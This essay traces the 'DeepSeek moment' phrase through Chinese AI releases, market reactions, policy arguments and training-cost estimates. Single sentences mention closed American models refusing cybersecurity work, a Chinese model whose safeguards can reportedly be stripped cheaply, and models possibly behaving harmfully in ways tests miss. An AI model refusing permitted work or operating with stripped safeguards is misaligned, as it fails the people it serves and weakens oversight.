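# The "DeepSeek moment": how cheap Chinese AI releases are used in arguments about US-China competition

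## Where the phrase came from and how it spread

A "DeepSeek moment" is a sudden, cheap and strong Chinese technology release that commentators present as a shock to American companies and a reason to change policy. The name comes from DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, China. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model (a language model that works through a problem in writing before answering). A week later American technology shares fell sharply. Journalists, analysts and officials have since applied the phrase to other Chinese AI models, a cancer drug and a fighter jet.

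The full story has six parts. The release is a surprise, costs little to build or use, and comes from China. The developer usually publishes the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can download and modify it. An American incumbent such as OpenAI or the chip designer Nvidia then looks weaker, and the United States is supposed to learn something from the episode. Many later cases lack one or more of these parts, and people who use the phrase differ on which parts count. Global Times' *More 'DeepSeek moments' ahead* (2026), a commentary from a Chinese state newspaper, defines the phrase as a Chinese team building a high-performance model with limited resources and so upsetting accepted views of the gap between the two countries. That definition does not include share prices. People's Daily Online's *Beyond Sputnik* (2026) uses the phrase even more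 loosely, for China's "transformative, cost-effective technological breakthroughs" in general.

### The Sputnik comparison

Both Chinese articles explain the phrase by referring to an older one, "Sputnik moment", which has come to mean any event that convinces a country it is losing a technological contest. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957, and many Americans concluded that their country had fallen behind. In 1958 Congress created NASA and passed the National Defense Education Act, which paid for teaching in science, mathematics and foreign languages.

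The alarm of 1957 also fed a false belief that the Soviet Union led the United States in long-range missiles. Politicians, including John F. Kennedy, warned of this "missile gap". By 1961, photographs from American spy satellites had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful of these missiles, far fewer than the United States. Sputnik is therefore a mixed precedent, because the alarm that led to funding for schools and a space programme also led people to misjudge their rival's strength. The technology writer M.G. Siegler (2026) adds in *DeepSought* that the United States was itself close to reaching space in 1957, so Sputnik sped up work already in progress.

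Before DeepSeek, Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who once ran Google's business in China, had written about a Sputnik moment in AI that took China by surprise. His 2018 book *AI Superpowers* used the term for the victories of AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, at the board game Go. AlphaGo beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and the Chinese champion Ke Jie in 2017. Kai-Fu Lee linked these defeats to the national AI plan that the Chinese government issued in July 2017.

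American public figures had compared Chinese advances to Sputnik several times before R1 came out, so the comparison was already familiar and somewhat overused. In *Is China About to Produce the Next ‘Sputnik Moment’?*, a ChinaFile online discussion among China specialists, one contributor lists President Barack Obama on high-speed rail in 2011, Senator Mark Warner on 5G mobile networks in 2019 and General Mark Milley on hypersonic missiles in 2021. The contributor thinks each repetition "slightly cheapens the term" and makes a response on the scale of 1958 less likely.

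### How sudden was R1?

DeepSeek opened a preview of R1 to users on 20 November 2024, two months before the full release. It also published scores in which the model matched or beat OpenAI's o1-preview, then the best-known reasoning model, on some mathematics tests. In late December it released V3, the general model on which it built R1. It released the finished R1 on 20 January 2025, the same week that the new Trump administration presented Stargate, a $500 billion AI investment programme.

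For several days the argument stayed mostly among people who follow AI. On 24 January Neal Khosla, a technology founder, posted that DeepSeek was a Chinese state "psyop" and that the company was faking its low costs. On Sunday 26 January the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote, "Deepseek R1 is AI's Sputnik moment." *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’* (Hetzner, 2025) reproduced both posts on Monday morning, before American markets opened, and reported that traders already expected Nvidia to open more than 10% down.

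On 27 January, one week after DeepSeek's release, Nvidia lost 17%, or roughly $600 billion of market value, according to Fortune (2025). Shares in the chip companies Broadcom, TSMC and ASML also fell, and Nolan (2025) put the loss across American shares at $1 trillion. That evening, at a House Republican dinner in Miami, President Donald Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry (Office of the Federal Register, 2025). Nolan noted that Trump also welcomed the news, since a faster and cheaper way of building AI could help the United States too.

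The events of that week are hard to reconcile with accounts of DeepSeek as a sudden surprise. Another ChinaFile contributor contrasts the episode with 1957, when American intelligence had little insight into the secretive Soviet space programme. DeepSeek had published its methods in papers and put its weights online, but hardly anyone in the United States had looked. The contributor calls this an "attention failure", as opposed to the intelligence failure behind Sputnik.

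Data from the social network Bluesky fit this account. In *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky*, Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez (2026) tracked posts containing "deepseek" or "deep seek" in seventeen communities of users. In the groups closest to the field (AI research, general AI discussion, computer science and engineering), these posts rose a little soon after 20 January. Groups farther from the field stayed largely flat until 27 January. Activity then peaked at nearly the same time in ten of the eleven groups with enough data, between 1.3 and 1.6 days after the start of 27 January.

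The researchers also separated two reasons a person might start posting. One is a direct response to outside news, which they estimated from users who followed nobody already posting on the subject. On 27 January, the rate of such responses was about 19 times its ordinary level among AI researchers and 505 times among sociologists and anthropologists, who had barely mentioned DeepSeek before. The other is contagion between users, which the researchers summarized as R₀ = (β/γ) × λ. Here β is the rate at which interest passes along a single "follow" link, γ is the rate at which people drop the subject, and λ measures how strongly the shape of the network amplifies the spread. When R₀ is above 1, interest can keep spreading from user to user. In ten of the eleven groups, R₀ was above 1 at the peak of the DeepSeek episode.

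So people reacted to each other as well as to DeepSeek's model, and the shock was greatest in relative terms where attention had been lowest. The study is limited as evidence on the delay because Bluesky users don't represent the public, still less the investors who sold Nvidia, and because the researchers chose 27 January as the date of the event beforehand. They based that choice on the press coverage, the market fall and DeepSeek's rise past ChatGPT to the top of Apple's American App Store. The researchers' model of the burst cannot explain why it took a week to come.

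The panic did not last. Nvidia's shares had largely recovered within a couple of weeks, Siegler recalls, and later that year it became the first company worth $5 trillion. By January 2026, DeepSeek's app had dropped out of the top 500 in the American App Store. That month, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode "a massive overreaction in the West".

### Later models, from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3

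People kept using the phrase after the panic had passed because other Chinese companies kept releasing models that prompted the comparison. On 11 July 2025 Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, launched Kimi K2, an open-weight model. K2 has a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion at a time, which reduces the computing power it needs. Within days the journal *Nature* had described it as "another DeepSeek moment". Xinhua's *Chinese AI model Kimi K2 marks 'another DeepSeek moment': Nature* (2025) reported this to Chinese readers, along with the article's suggestion that a second strong model within six months pointed to a trend rather than an isolated success.

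Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, also used the phrase but expected a weaker effect. His post *Kimi K2 and when "DeepSeek Moments" become normal* gives two reasons why K2 would be a much slower kind of shock than R1. First, Lambert writes that R1 was the first model to show people its chain of reasoning, and that this drew in many users from outside the technical community. K2 answers without a long chain of reasoning, so it lacked that novelty. Second, the public had already heard about DeepSeek's low training costs in January, so another low number would astonish people less.

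Lambert also describes how rumour can make an American incumbent look shaken by a release. On the day K2 came out, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, announced a delay to the company's own open-weight model, saying it needed more safety testing. Many observers took the delay as a retreat in response to K2. Someone at OpenAI told Lambert that this rumour was very likely untrue. Lambert commented that a company on the defensive cannot control such stories. That is fair, but it also means the stories are weak evidence that a release worried a competitor.

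In November 2025 Moonshot released K2 Thinking, a version of K2 that, unlike the original, reasons at length. The broadcaster CNBC reported that it cost only $4.6 million to train, but Moonshot did not comment on the figure. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, asked "Is this another DeepSeek moment?" in a post quoted in The Star's *Why new model of China’s Moonshot AI stirs ‘DeepSeek moment’ debate*. He also wondered whether to expect one every couple of months.

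A release's quality has not reliably determined whether it gets called a DeepSeek moment. In July 2025 Lambert said that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba's Qwen team, had open models that were plainly more useful than the best American one, yet no single Qwen release became famous as a DeepSeek moment. DeepSeek's own next flagship, V4, appeared in April 2026 at a very low price and could run on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, but it did not shock markets as its predecessor had. In the Bluesky data, which run to the start of August 2026, mentions of DeepSeek never again came near their January 2025 peak. Two months after V4, a rival start-up, Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), released GLM-5.2, a model strong at programming. According to Global Times, many media outlets were soon calling it "another DeepSeek moment" or "DeepSeek 2.0".

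Moonshot presented Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Arena, a company that ranks models by users' blind votes, placed it first for programming web pages and other interfaces. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* began, "America's commanding lead in advanced AI is gone." *Another 'DeepSeek moment'?* (Liu, 2026) quotes a strategist at the bank UBS who asked what would happen if Chinese models became "much better – and much cheaper". Downloadable weights are usually part of the story, but this alarm began while Moonshot was still planning to publish K3's weights on 27 July, eleven days after presenting the model.

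Markets fell on the Friday. The losses listed in Gordon (2026), *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock*, differ a good deal from those of 2025. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, lost 7% although it had just reported a 77% rise in quarterly operating profit. SoftBank, a Japanese investor in OpenAI, lost 9%. By 2 p.m. in New York, Nvidia was down only 1.2% and the Nasdaq 100 index 1.0%. The steepest drop on the list, almost 30%, was in the Hong Kong shares of Z.ai, a Chinese competitor of Moonshot. Investors may simply have sold Z.ai because a better product had appeared in its own market; a Chinese victory over America would hardly be a reason to sell it. Chip shares were already falling before K3 came out. Gordon writes that the launch "seemed to make things worse", but nobody can tell from one day's prices how much of the loss was due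 to the model.

*A Chinese Pink Floyd fan is giving Claude and Chat their own DeepSeek moment* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes the technology analyst Patrick Moorhead, who called the response to K3 an "overreaction shockingly similar" to the one in 2025. Moorhead still expected K3 to put pressure on Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue.

Lambert wrote only about K2, but his two reasons can be tested against the later releases. Visible reasoning was no longer new when K2 Thinking came out, so the model gained little from it. The point about cost holds up better. By July 2026 DeepSeek charged $0.87 for a million tokens (the word-pieces that a model reads and writes) of V4's output, while Moonshot charged $15 for K3's, the highest price yet for a Chinese model. K3 still drew more attention than V4. People had come to expect Chinese models to be cheap, but they were still surprised by how close K3 seemed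 to the best American models.

Expectations about timing also mattered. V4 was long overdue, and commentators had been saying since January that it was about to arrive. When it did, the US government's testing centre judged it about eight months behind the leading American systems, which was roughly what American companies and officials already believed. K3 came sooner than forecast. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had not expected a Chinese model of that strength for another six months, and Elon Musk had suggested early 2027. Judging by these few cases, a release shocks people when it beats influential people's recent predictions, and the size of the shock depends on those predictions as much as on the model. Investors' mood also plays a part, but the July sell-off makes its effect hard to isolate.

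### Beyond language models

The phrase was being used outside AI within about two months of R1's release. In March 2025 media outlets were calling a cancer drug the DeepSeek moment of Chinese biotechnology, according to Shen's *Chinese drug maker Akeso hailed as biotech’s ‘DeepSeek moment’ amid US competition*. The drug, Akeso's ivonescimab, had been compared in a late-stage lung-cancer trial with pembrolizumab, the world's best-selling cancer medicine, made by the American company Merck. Half of the patients on ivonescimab went 11.1 months or longer without their disease getting worse, against 5.8 months for pembrolizumab. Akeso had presented these findings at an international conference in September 2024, four months before R1's release, so the phrase was applied to a result that was already public. The Next Web's *Akeso’s lung cancer drug reduces death risk by 34%*, on a further trial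 in 2026, still introduces the drug by that name.

The phrase then spread to weapons. In May 2025 India and Pakistan fought an air battle in which, by Pakistan's account, its Chinese-made J-10 fighters shot down the Indian air force's French-made Rafale jets. "This is another 'DeepSeek moment' for China," wrote Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel of the Chinese army now at Tsinghua University (Zhou, in *印巴空战是中国的又一个“DeepSeek时刻”*). Taylor Fravel, an American scholar of the Chinese military, disagreed in Bloomberg News' *Chinese Weapons Gain Credibility After Pakistan-India Conflict* (2025). Fravel said the label was wrong because the jet's design was not new, though the battle could still be significant. Fravel was using the phrase in its original sense, which requires a new product, while Zhou applied it to any Chinese product that had proved itself against a Western one.

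Zhou's wording also shows a change in the phrase's meaning. A Sputnik moment happens to the country alarmed by a rival's achievement, as America was in 1957 and, in Kai-Fu Lee's telling, China was in 2017. O'Brien's headline keeps that usage, since the American chatbots are the ones having the DeepSeek moment. Zhou writes of a moment "for China", and those who hailed Akeso's drug likewise meant an achievement of the Chinese industry, so in this usage the phrase means roughly "breakthrough". People's Daily Online accepts the term DeepSeek moment but rejects the comparison with Sputnik as a product of "Cold War mentality", and presents Chinese technology as a public good for all humanity. Global Times had said two weeks earlier that the new phrase "borrows from that same logic" as the old one, so Chinese state media have no single position.

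Comparisons between DeepSeek and robots have usually been warnings about the future. *The next AI shock*, an early 2026 *Washington Post* opinion article by Singer and Zvenyhorodskyi, two researchers at the American think tank the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, opens with "DeepSeek was a warning shot". They think the next surprise will come from China's lead in intelligent robots, drones and other autonomous machines. In March 2026 a House Homeland Security subcommittee held a hearing that discussed DeepSeek alongside Unitree, a Chinese maker of humanoid robots. One speaker, identified in IANS's *US warns of China AI, robot threat* as chairman Andrew Garbarino, recalled that R1 had led some to speak of "an AI Sputnik moment".

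Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, was more modest about the machines. In August 2026, in the week the company went public and its shares rose 460%, he said humanoid robots were still years away from their "ChatGPT moment", according to *CEO of viral backflipping robot company says robots are still years from ‘ChatGPT moment’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). That is a different standard from a "DeepSeek moment". ChatGPT brought an existing technology into everyday use, so to match it a robot maker has to win over customers, regardless of their country.

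## What rival camps conclude from these releases

Within days of Kimi K3's launch in July 2026, prominent Americans had drawn different lessons from it. David Sacks, an AI investor and adviser to President Trump, blamed regulation. The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla agreed, and added that American immigration policy was scaring away talented people. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, wanted Congress to investigate its spending, and pointed to a Goldman Sachs chart in which American cloud companies invest about $1 trillion in 2027, some eight times the Chinese figure. Gavin Baker, an investment manager, thought K3 was bad for OpenAI and Anthropic but good for everyone else, because cheaper models help the companies that sell chips, power and software. All four reactions appear in TNW's *Trump’s AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows “how you lose the AI race”*.

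Each of these conclusions depends on a premise about why the model appeared or why it matters, beyond the fact that a Chinese company built a strong, cheap model. The same is true in the wider policy debate, where people have used Chinese releases to argue for deregulation, for American open-weight models, for keeping Chinese technology out, and for dropping the Sputnik comparison. Many of these people have money or political office at stake, which is a good reason to check their claims but doesn't make the claims false.

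### Race faster and regulate less

On 17 July, the day after the launch, Sacks called it "concerning" that a Chinese model had taken first place in Arena's web programming ranking. He complained that America was "tying itself in knots", citing bans on new data centres and a push for federal agencies to approve models before release. Other countries "won't play by our rules if we bog ourselves down", he wrote, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*.

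The strongest form of this argument is that American safety rules can make OpenAI wait for approval but cannot bind Moonshot. If Moonshot then publishes its weights, Americans can download a model as powerful as the one their own government is holding back, so the delay would harm the country and add little safety. Sacks accepts some rules and would handle risks "in a targeted way", but he credits "permissionless innovation" with America's success on the internet.

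Five weeks earlier, Anthropic (2026) had proposed much stricter rules for developers that use more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would have to bring in independent evaluators, and test their models and publish the results for the following dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

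Anthropic wrote that there should ultimately be a way to "block or deter" the release of models that pose significant catastrophic risks. Axios described this as standing authority for the government to block releases. The document is more tentative. It lists several options, including one that would require an agency to sue before it could stop a release, and leaves open the possibility that lawmakers might start with a lighter measure. Its second half proposes defences against biological and cyber attacks "wherever the capability originates", which partly addresses the problem of foreign models that American regulators cannot control.

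Sacks told Axios that the danger lay in "bureaucratic controls" promoted by, among others, "companies seeking regulatory capture", meaning companies that shape rules to their own advantage. Anthropic sells closed models and could gain from rules that burden its competitors, but the size thresholds would exempt small companies and cover Anthropic. Sacks also has interests as an investor, and he co-chairs the president's council of science advisers.

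The timing weakens Sacks's argument. Anthropic's proposal was not law when K3 came out, so it cannot explain why American companies had lost ground. State laws and data-centre bans might have slowed them, but Sacks would need to show that they did. He had also reached his conclusion before K3 existed. At Davos in January 2026, he said that with "1,200 different AI laws in the states" America could lose the race (Fortune, 2026).

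Sacks was arguing with people in Washington as well as with Anthropic. Nusca (2026) reported in *What will the White House do about China’s new open weight AI models?* that the Trump administration had recently begun to favour more intervention in AI. Over the weekend after the launch, Sacks also attacked the guardrails that American companies put on their models, calling the results "woke lobotomized models".

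In *An open letter to David Sacks*, Marcus accepted that China was closing the gap but denied that American regulation was the reason. He suggested that the United States consider working with China instead of starting a new cold war.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, uses the name "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. Abiri disputes the three assumptions behind it: that a technological lead will last, that regulation slows innovation a great deal, and that moving faster makes the country safer overall. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months, so moving faster gives only a brief lead. Clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty, and weaker oversight makes it easier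 for anyone to use AI for propaganda or biological weapons. If every country removes its safeguards to win the race, all of them become more exposed to these threats.

Abiri also argues that the race story persists because it serves those who tell it, as technology companies prefer freedom to accountability and politicians prefer simple stories. That may explain why the story is popular, but it is not evidence that the story is wrong.

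The point about short leads is more important, and it can support either side. Abiri concludes that a lead of a few months is not worth a permanent loss of safety. Sacks could answer that a delay of the same length would erase that lead. So the disagreement depends heavily on how long safety rules delay an AI company. Abiri acknowledges that much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules, which is indirect evidence at best.

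### Build American open models

Lambert drew a different lesson from Kimi K2 in July 2025. He worried that the West was falling further behind on open models, whatever its lead in closed ones. In Interconnects, he called for funding "great, open science projects in the U.S. and Europe" and asked the leaders of American companies that build closed models to rethink their long-term position. Otherwise, he wrote, the West would not remain the foundation for others' AI research.

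This argument assumes that influence comes from having people build on your models, as well as from having the best one. Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, makes the same point in *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI*, and estimates that Chinese models offer about 90% of the capability of American ones at a fraction of the cost. Developers can also adapt them to their own data. Some evidence suggests that this appeals to customers. In October 2026 the three most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for many companies' models, were all Chinese, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. OpenRouter is only one part of the market, though, and its users are already comparing options.

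Alex Rampell, a partner at Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, was more cheerful about R1. Five days after Andreessen's Sputnik post, Rampell (2025) argued in *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People* that American companies could use and copy an excellent model that a Chinese hedge fund had paid for. He also argued that cheaper AI would lead to many new applications and so increase total demand for AI. He compared this to James Watt's steam engine, which used coal more efficiently and thereby increased the total amount of coal people burned, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox.

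Rampell also argued that R1 proved President Biden's AI policy had backfired. American officials had feared that China would copy American open models, but now Americans were copying a Chinese one. Rampell overstated the policy, however, by saying that Biden's executive order sought to "bar open source". The order required developers of very large models to report safety tests to the government and commissioned a study of open weights.

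Lambert and Rampell both have a stake in open models. Lambert previously worked on Olmo, the research institute Ai2's family of open models. Rampell's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in start-ups, many of which would benefit from cheap models made by someone else. Lambert wants the government to fund open research, while Rampell wants "low regulatory burdens", which is close to what Sacks wants.

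Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but personally supports open models, raised a serious objection after K3. He called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", meaning that they slow AI development. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, Lambert agrees with the reasoning and explains that free models force closed companies to lower their prices, which leaves them less profit to spend on the next model. Investors also value these companies less, so they raise less money.

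Lambert welcomes this effect because it would give society more time to deal with new capabilities, leave less power in the hands of a few companies, and let more businesses afford AI. He still wants and expects American companies to make the best models. The two aims conflict, and K3's release cannot settle which should come first. A government that wants the strongest possible model as soon as possible has a reason to protect the profits of closed companies, but if it wants widespread use, it has a reason to let open models cut those profits.

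Congress has begun to take up the idea. *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, September 2026) described legislation to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. The plan to publicise those risks reflects a more hostile view of the same releases.

### Keep Chinese technology out

In his opening statement at the House hearing of 17 March 2026 on DeepSeek and Unitree, Vince Fong, a California Republican, brought up the Sputnik comparison, then said that the real story was how DeepSeek had built R1 (House Homeland Security Committee, *Rep. Fong Delivers Opening Statement in Hearing on Threats Posed by PRC*, 2026). American companies had accused DeepSeek of distillation, which means training its model on the outputs of theirs. Based on these companies' accusations, Fong said that DeepSeek "stole from them".

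If R1 was largely a copy, it shows that American companies failed to protect their work, not that they were slow or that American rules were too strict. But the accusers compete with DeepSeek, and distillation is hard to measure from outside. Lambert and Chan both think distillation cannot account for K3, though that does not settle the question of R1.

Fong saw the same pattern in DeepSeek and Unitree as in solar panels, drones and electric cars. In his account, Chinese companies copy or buy American technology, receive state support, undercut competitors, and then use their market position to collect data and extend Beijing's influence. On this view, the low price that Rampell called a gift is part of the threat. Fong noted that DeepSeek's app stores users' data in China, where the authorities can demand it, and that researchers had found flaws in Unitree's robots that could give outsiders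 access to live camera feeds. US police departments and universities already use these robots. Fong wanted Congress to stop federal funding for such products and to invest in trusted American ones.

The witnesses included a vice-president of Boston Dynamics, an American company that competes with Unitree, and Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which sells data for training AI. Fenkell (2026), in *Statement by Max Fenkell*, cited Scale's internal estimate that China controls roughly 90% of the commercial market in data for training robots, and asked Congress to investigate this dependence as a security threat. He also called regulation that handicaps American companies "a strategic concession to Beijing", so the hearing included Sacks's argument as well as Fong's.

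On 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published the fullest case for exclusion, a joint report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. The committees' Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, compare these models to telecoms equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen think AI models will be harder to remove. A company can download a model, modify it, rename it and build it into another product, and customers may then not know where it came from.

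IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) summarizes what Airbnb and DoorDash told the investigators about their use of Chinese models. Airbnb runs modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, one of which helps handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimated that replacing one model, embedded in a larger system, could take six months. These figures show that the models are useful and that at least one would be inconvenient to replace, though six months is much less than the years it took to replace Huawei's equipment.

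Other details further weaken the comparison with Huawei. Both companies said they had paid Chinese developers nothing. Airbnb runs its models on servers in the United States, and the committees accept that this substantially reduces the risk of sending users' data to China. The remaining worry is that the models themselves might behave in harmful ways that ordinary tests do not catch. That worry applies even when no data leaves the country, and it is the strongest reason for treating a model's origin as a risk in itself.

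The title of the House Select Committee on China's press release, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), suggests that Beijing is to blame. But the report finds that American companies use these models because the United States has no open-weight alternative at the price and performance they want. Its recommendations therefore begin with "Build the American Alternative", which is consistent with Lambert's position. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the twelve recommendations also include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, which is well short of a general ban.

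Lambert argues against going further because he thinks governments cannot effectively ban a file that anyone can copy, and that bad actors would be the last to comply. The report describes a Zhipu model that can reportedly build complete cyberattacks without help, and whose safeguards a user can remove for a few thousand dollars. Keeping that model out of American companies would not stop foreign hackers from using it. It could also leave defenders worse off, since closed American models often refuse cybersecurity work that an open model will do. The chairmen partly answer this by also proposing to share information about threats and strengthen defences. Lambert concedes that an open-weight model far ahead of all others would be dangerous.

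Others object on economic grounds. After K3, Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser, praised the investor Bill Gurley's view that "we need to let the free market work". Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026) quoted Chinese experts who called the inquiry politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. The warning about costs is plausible because low cost is one of the main reasons these companies chose Chinese models, though Global Times, as a Chinese state newspaper, has an obvious interest in that conclusion.

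In November, White House officials were considering a milder measure that would make companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to a Reuters story carried by The Jerusalem Post. Disclosure would discourage the use of these models without a new restriction that might anger industry or Beijing. Trump had just returned from a friendly meeting with President Xi Jinping when the chairmen published their report.

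### Reject the Sputnik comparison

Some commentators think the alarm itself is the mistake. In *DeepSeek and the Not-So-Sputnik Moment*, the newspaper columnist Kenan Malik (2025) wrote that the comparison with Sputnik revealed "less about DeepSeek than about American neuroses". He argued that Sputnik did something nobody had done before, whereas R1 was no technical advance on existing chatbots and was just as prone to making things up. He thought R1's real effect was on the economics and mystique of AI, because Silicon Valley had presented its models as near-miraculous achievements that required enormous investment, and DeepSeek had made a comparable one cheaply. Malik suggested that if an American university had built R1, people would have celebrated it without a global panic.

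Yasir Atalan, a data fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, lists other differences from Sputnik in the center's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*. The Soviet Union built Sputnik largely without American help, while DeepSeek used American-designed chips and drew on shared research. AI competition also consists of many small steps, so no single release can decide it the way the first satellite decided the race to orbit.

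Yet Atalan keeps much of the argument that usually goes with the Sputnik comparison. Atalan says R1 was not a Sputnik moment "yet", but the next Chinese breakthrough might be one unless Washington invests in AI infrastructure, encourages open-source development and revises its export controls. Those who reject the analogy can therefore still make the usual demand for action, citing a future shock instead of R1.

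In RUSI's *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, Huw Roberts takes a Sputnik moment to mean that China has surpassed American capabilities. R1 did not meet this standard, since Western companies already knew many of DeepSeek's techniques and could build on its published work with more computing power. Roberts describes two ways a Sputnik moment might happen. China could put cheap AI to better use across its economy, and Americans would realise only slowly that they had fallen behind. Or Chinese researchers could succeed with a different approach, such as AI modelled on the brain, while American companies kept building larger versions of their existing models.

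All three commentaries date from early 2025, and Moonshot's K3 is harder to dismiss than R1. K3 still falls narrowly short of Roberts's standard, since Lambert ranked Moonshot third in overall model performance, behind Anthropic and OpenAI. The route through everyday use now looks more relevant than it did, given what Airbnb and DoorDash told Congress.

People's Daily Online has a different reason for rejecting the Sputnik comparison, which it regards as Cold War thinking. Its article of 13 July 2026, published three days before K3's launch, traces the "DeepSeek Moment" to a Chinese tradition of harmony and shared benefit, and blames chip restrictions for widening the world's digital divide. It adds the premise that nobody needs to lose when China advances. Open weights partly support this premise, because people anywhere can use them. But the article's opening list of Chinese breakthroughs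 includes hypersonic systems, which are hard to present as benefiting other countries.

A harder test came three months later, on 16 October, when the Chinese government proposed export controls on 40 technologies. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reported that 14 would join the list of prohibited exports and 26 the list of restricted ones. Of the 40, 23 concern AI. They include top-ranked foundation models (large general-purpose models), advanced agents, chip design and large computing clusters, according to DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026).

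The draft would not end China's open releases. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that the draft exempts technology that is already public and foreign access to models through websites and apps, and promises simpler licences for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse, such as AI that writes malicious software by itself. It also called the revision routine and denied that it was aimed at any country. These reasons are not absurd, and Anthropic gives similar ones for regulating American models.

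Still, the proposal is hard to reconcile with the idea that Chinese AI belongs to everyone. Catherine Thorbecke, in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), concludes that Beijing is not cutting off the supply but is "making clear that it can". Under the draft, foreigners could keep the models they have already downloaded, but their access to the weights of the next top-ranked model could depend on a licence from the Chinese government.

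## Were the models as cheap and as close as the story says?

Nearly everyone in this debate, from Sacks to the House chairmen, starts from the claim that Chinese companies built cheap models that came close to the best American ones. "Cheap" can mean that a model cost little to train or that customers pay little to use it, and the two need separate checks. How close the models came depends heavily on which tests are used.

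### What the $5.6 million covers

The famous training cost comes from DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek counted GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour) on Nvidia's H800, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and multiplied them by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour:

2,788,000 GPU-hours × $2 = $5,576,000

Pretraining, in which the model learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of text, took 2,664,000 of those hours. DeepSeek used another 119,000 hours to teach the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 for the final stage, which adapts it to users' needs. With 2,048 chips, pretraining took a little under two months.

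DeepSeek noted that this sum leaves out earlier research and the trial runs that tested designs and data. It covers only chip rental, so it also omits salaries and whatever the company paid for its own chips.

The number of GPU-hours is believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) gives general formulas that predict about 2.5 million hours for a model of V3's design. The same formulas give a cost of only $2.9 million because they assume a lower rental price for computing, so the dollar figure depends a good deal on that assumption.

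V3 also took little computing to train by the standards of its time. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares it with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed no better despite using better chips and eleven times as many GPU-hours (30.84 million). Most of the difference probably comes from V3's "mixture of experts" design, which uses only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters for each token. Llama uses all 405 billion, also about eleven times as many, and Meta trained it on a similar amount of text.

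The $5.6 million figure is for V3, though people often quote it as the cost of R1. DeepSeek published a figure for R1 in September 2025, eight months after the market panic. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the extra training that turned V3 into R1 cost $294,000, which brings the total for both stages to about $5.9 million. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports that outside estimates for V3 range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars.

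### Was V3 cheaper than expected?

Many people compared the cost of a single DeepSeek training run with the billions that American companies spend in total. Dario Amodei objected to this comparison within days of the panic. He wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's to train". He also cited reports, which he could not confirm, that DeepSeek owned 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips worth about $1 billion. If so, DeepSeek's total spending was not vastly different from that of American AI companies.

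Amodei then estimated how cheap V3 should have been if nothing unusual had happened. He guessed that the cost of training a model to a given standard falls about fourfold each year, as researchers find better methods and chips improve. He also judged V3 to be about twofold behind the leading American models on the scaling curve, which relates a model's performance to the computing power used to train it. A weaker model needs less computing power, so the two factors multiply:

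4 (a year of progress) × 2 (lower performance) = 8

A model like V3 would therefore be "on trend" if it cost an eighth as much as an American model from a year earlier. Eight times $5.6 million is about $45 million, or roughly "a few $10M's". Amodei concluded that V3 was an expected point on a falling cost curve, and that the news was that a Chinese company had reached it first.

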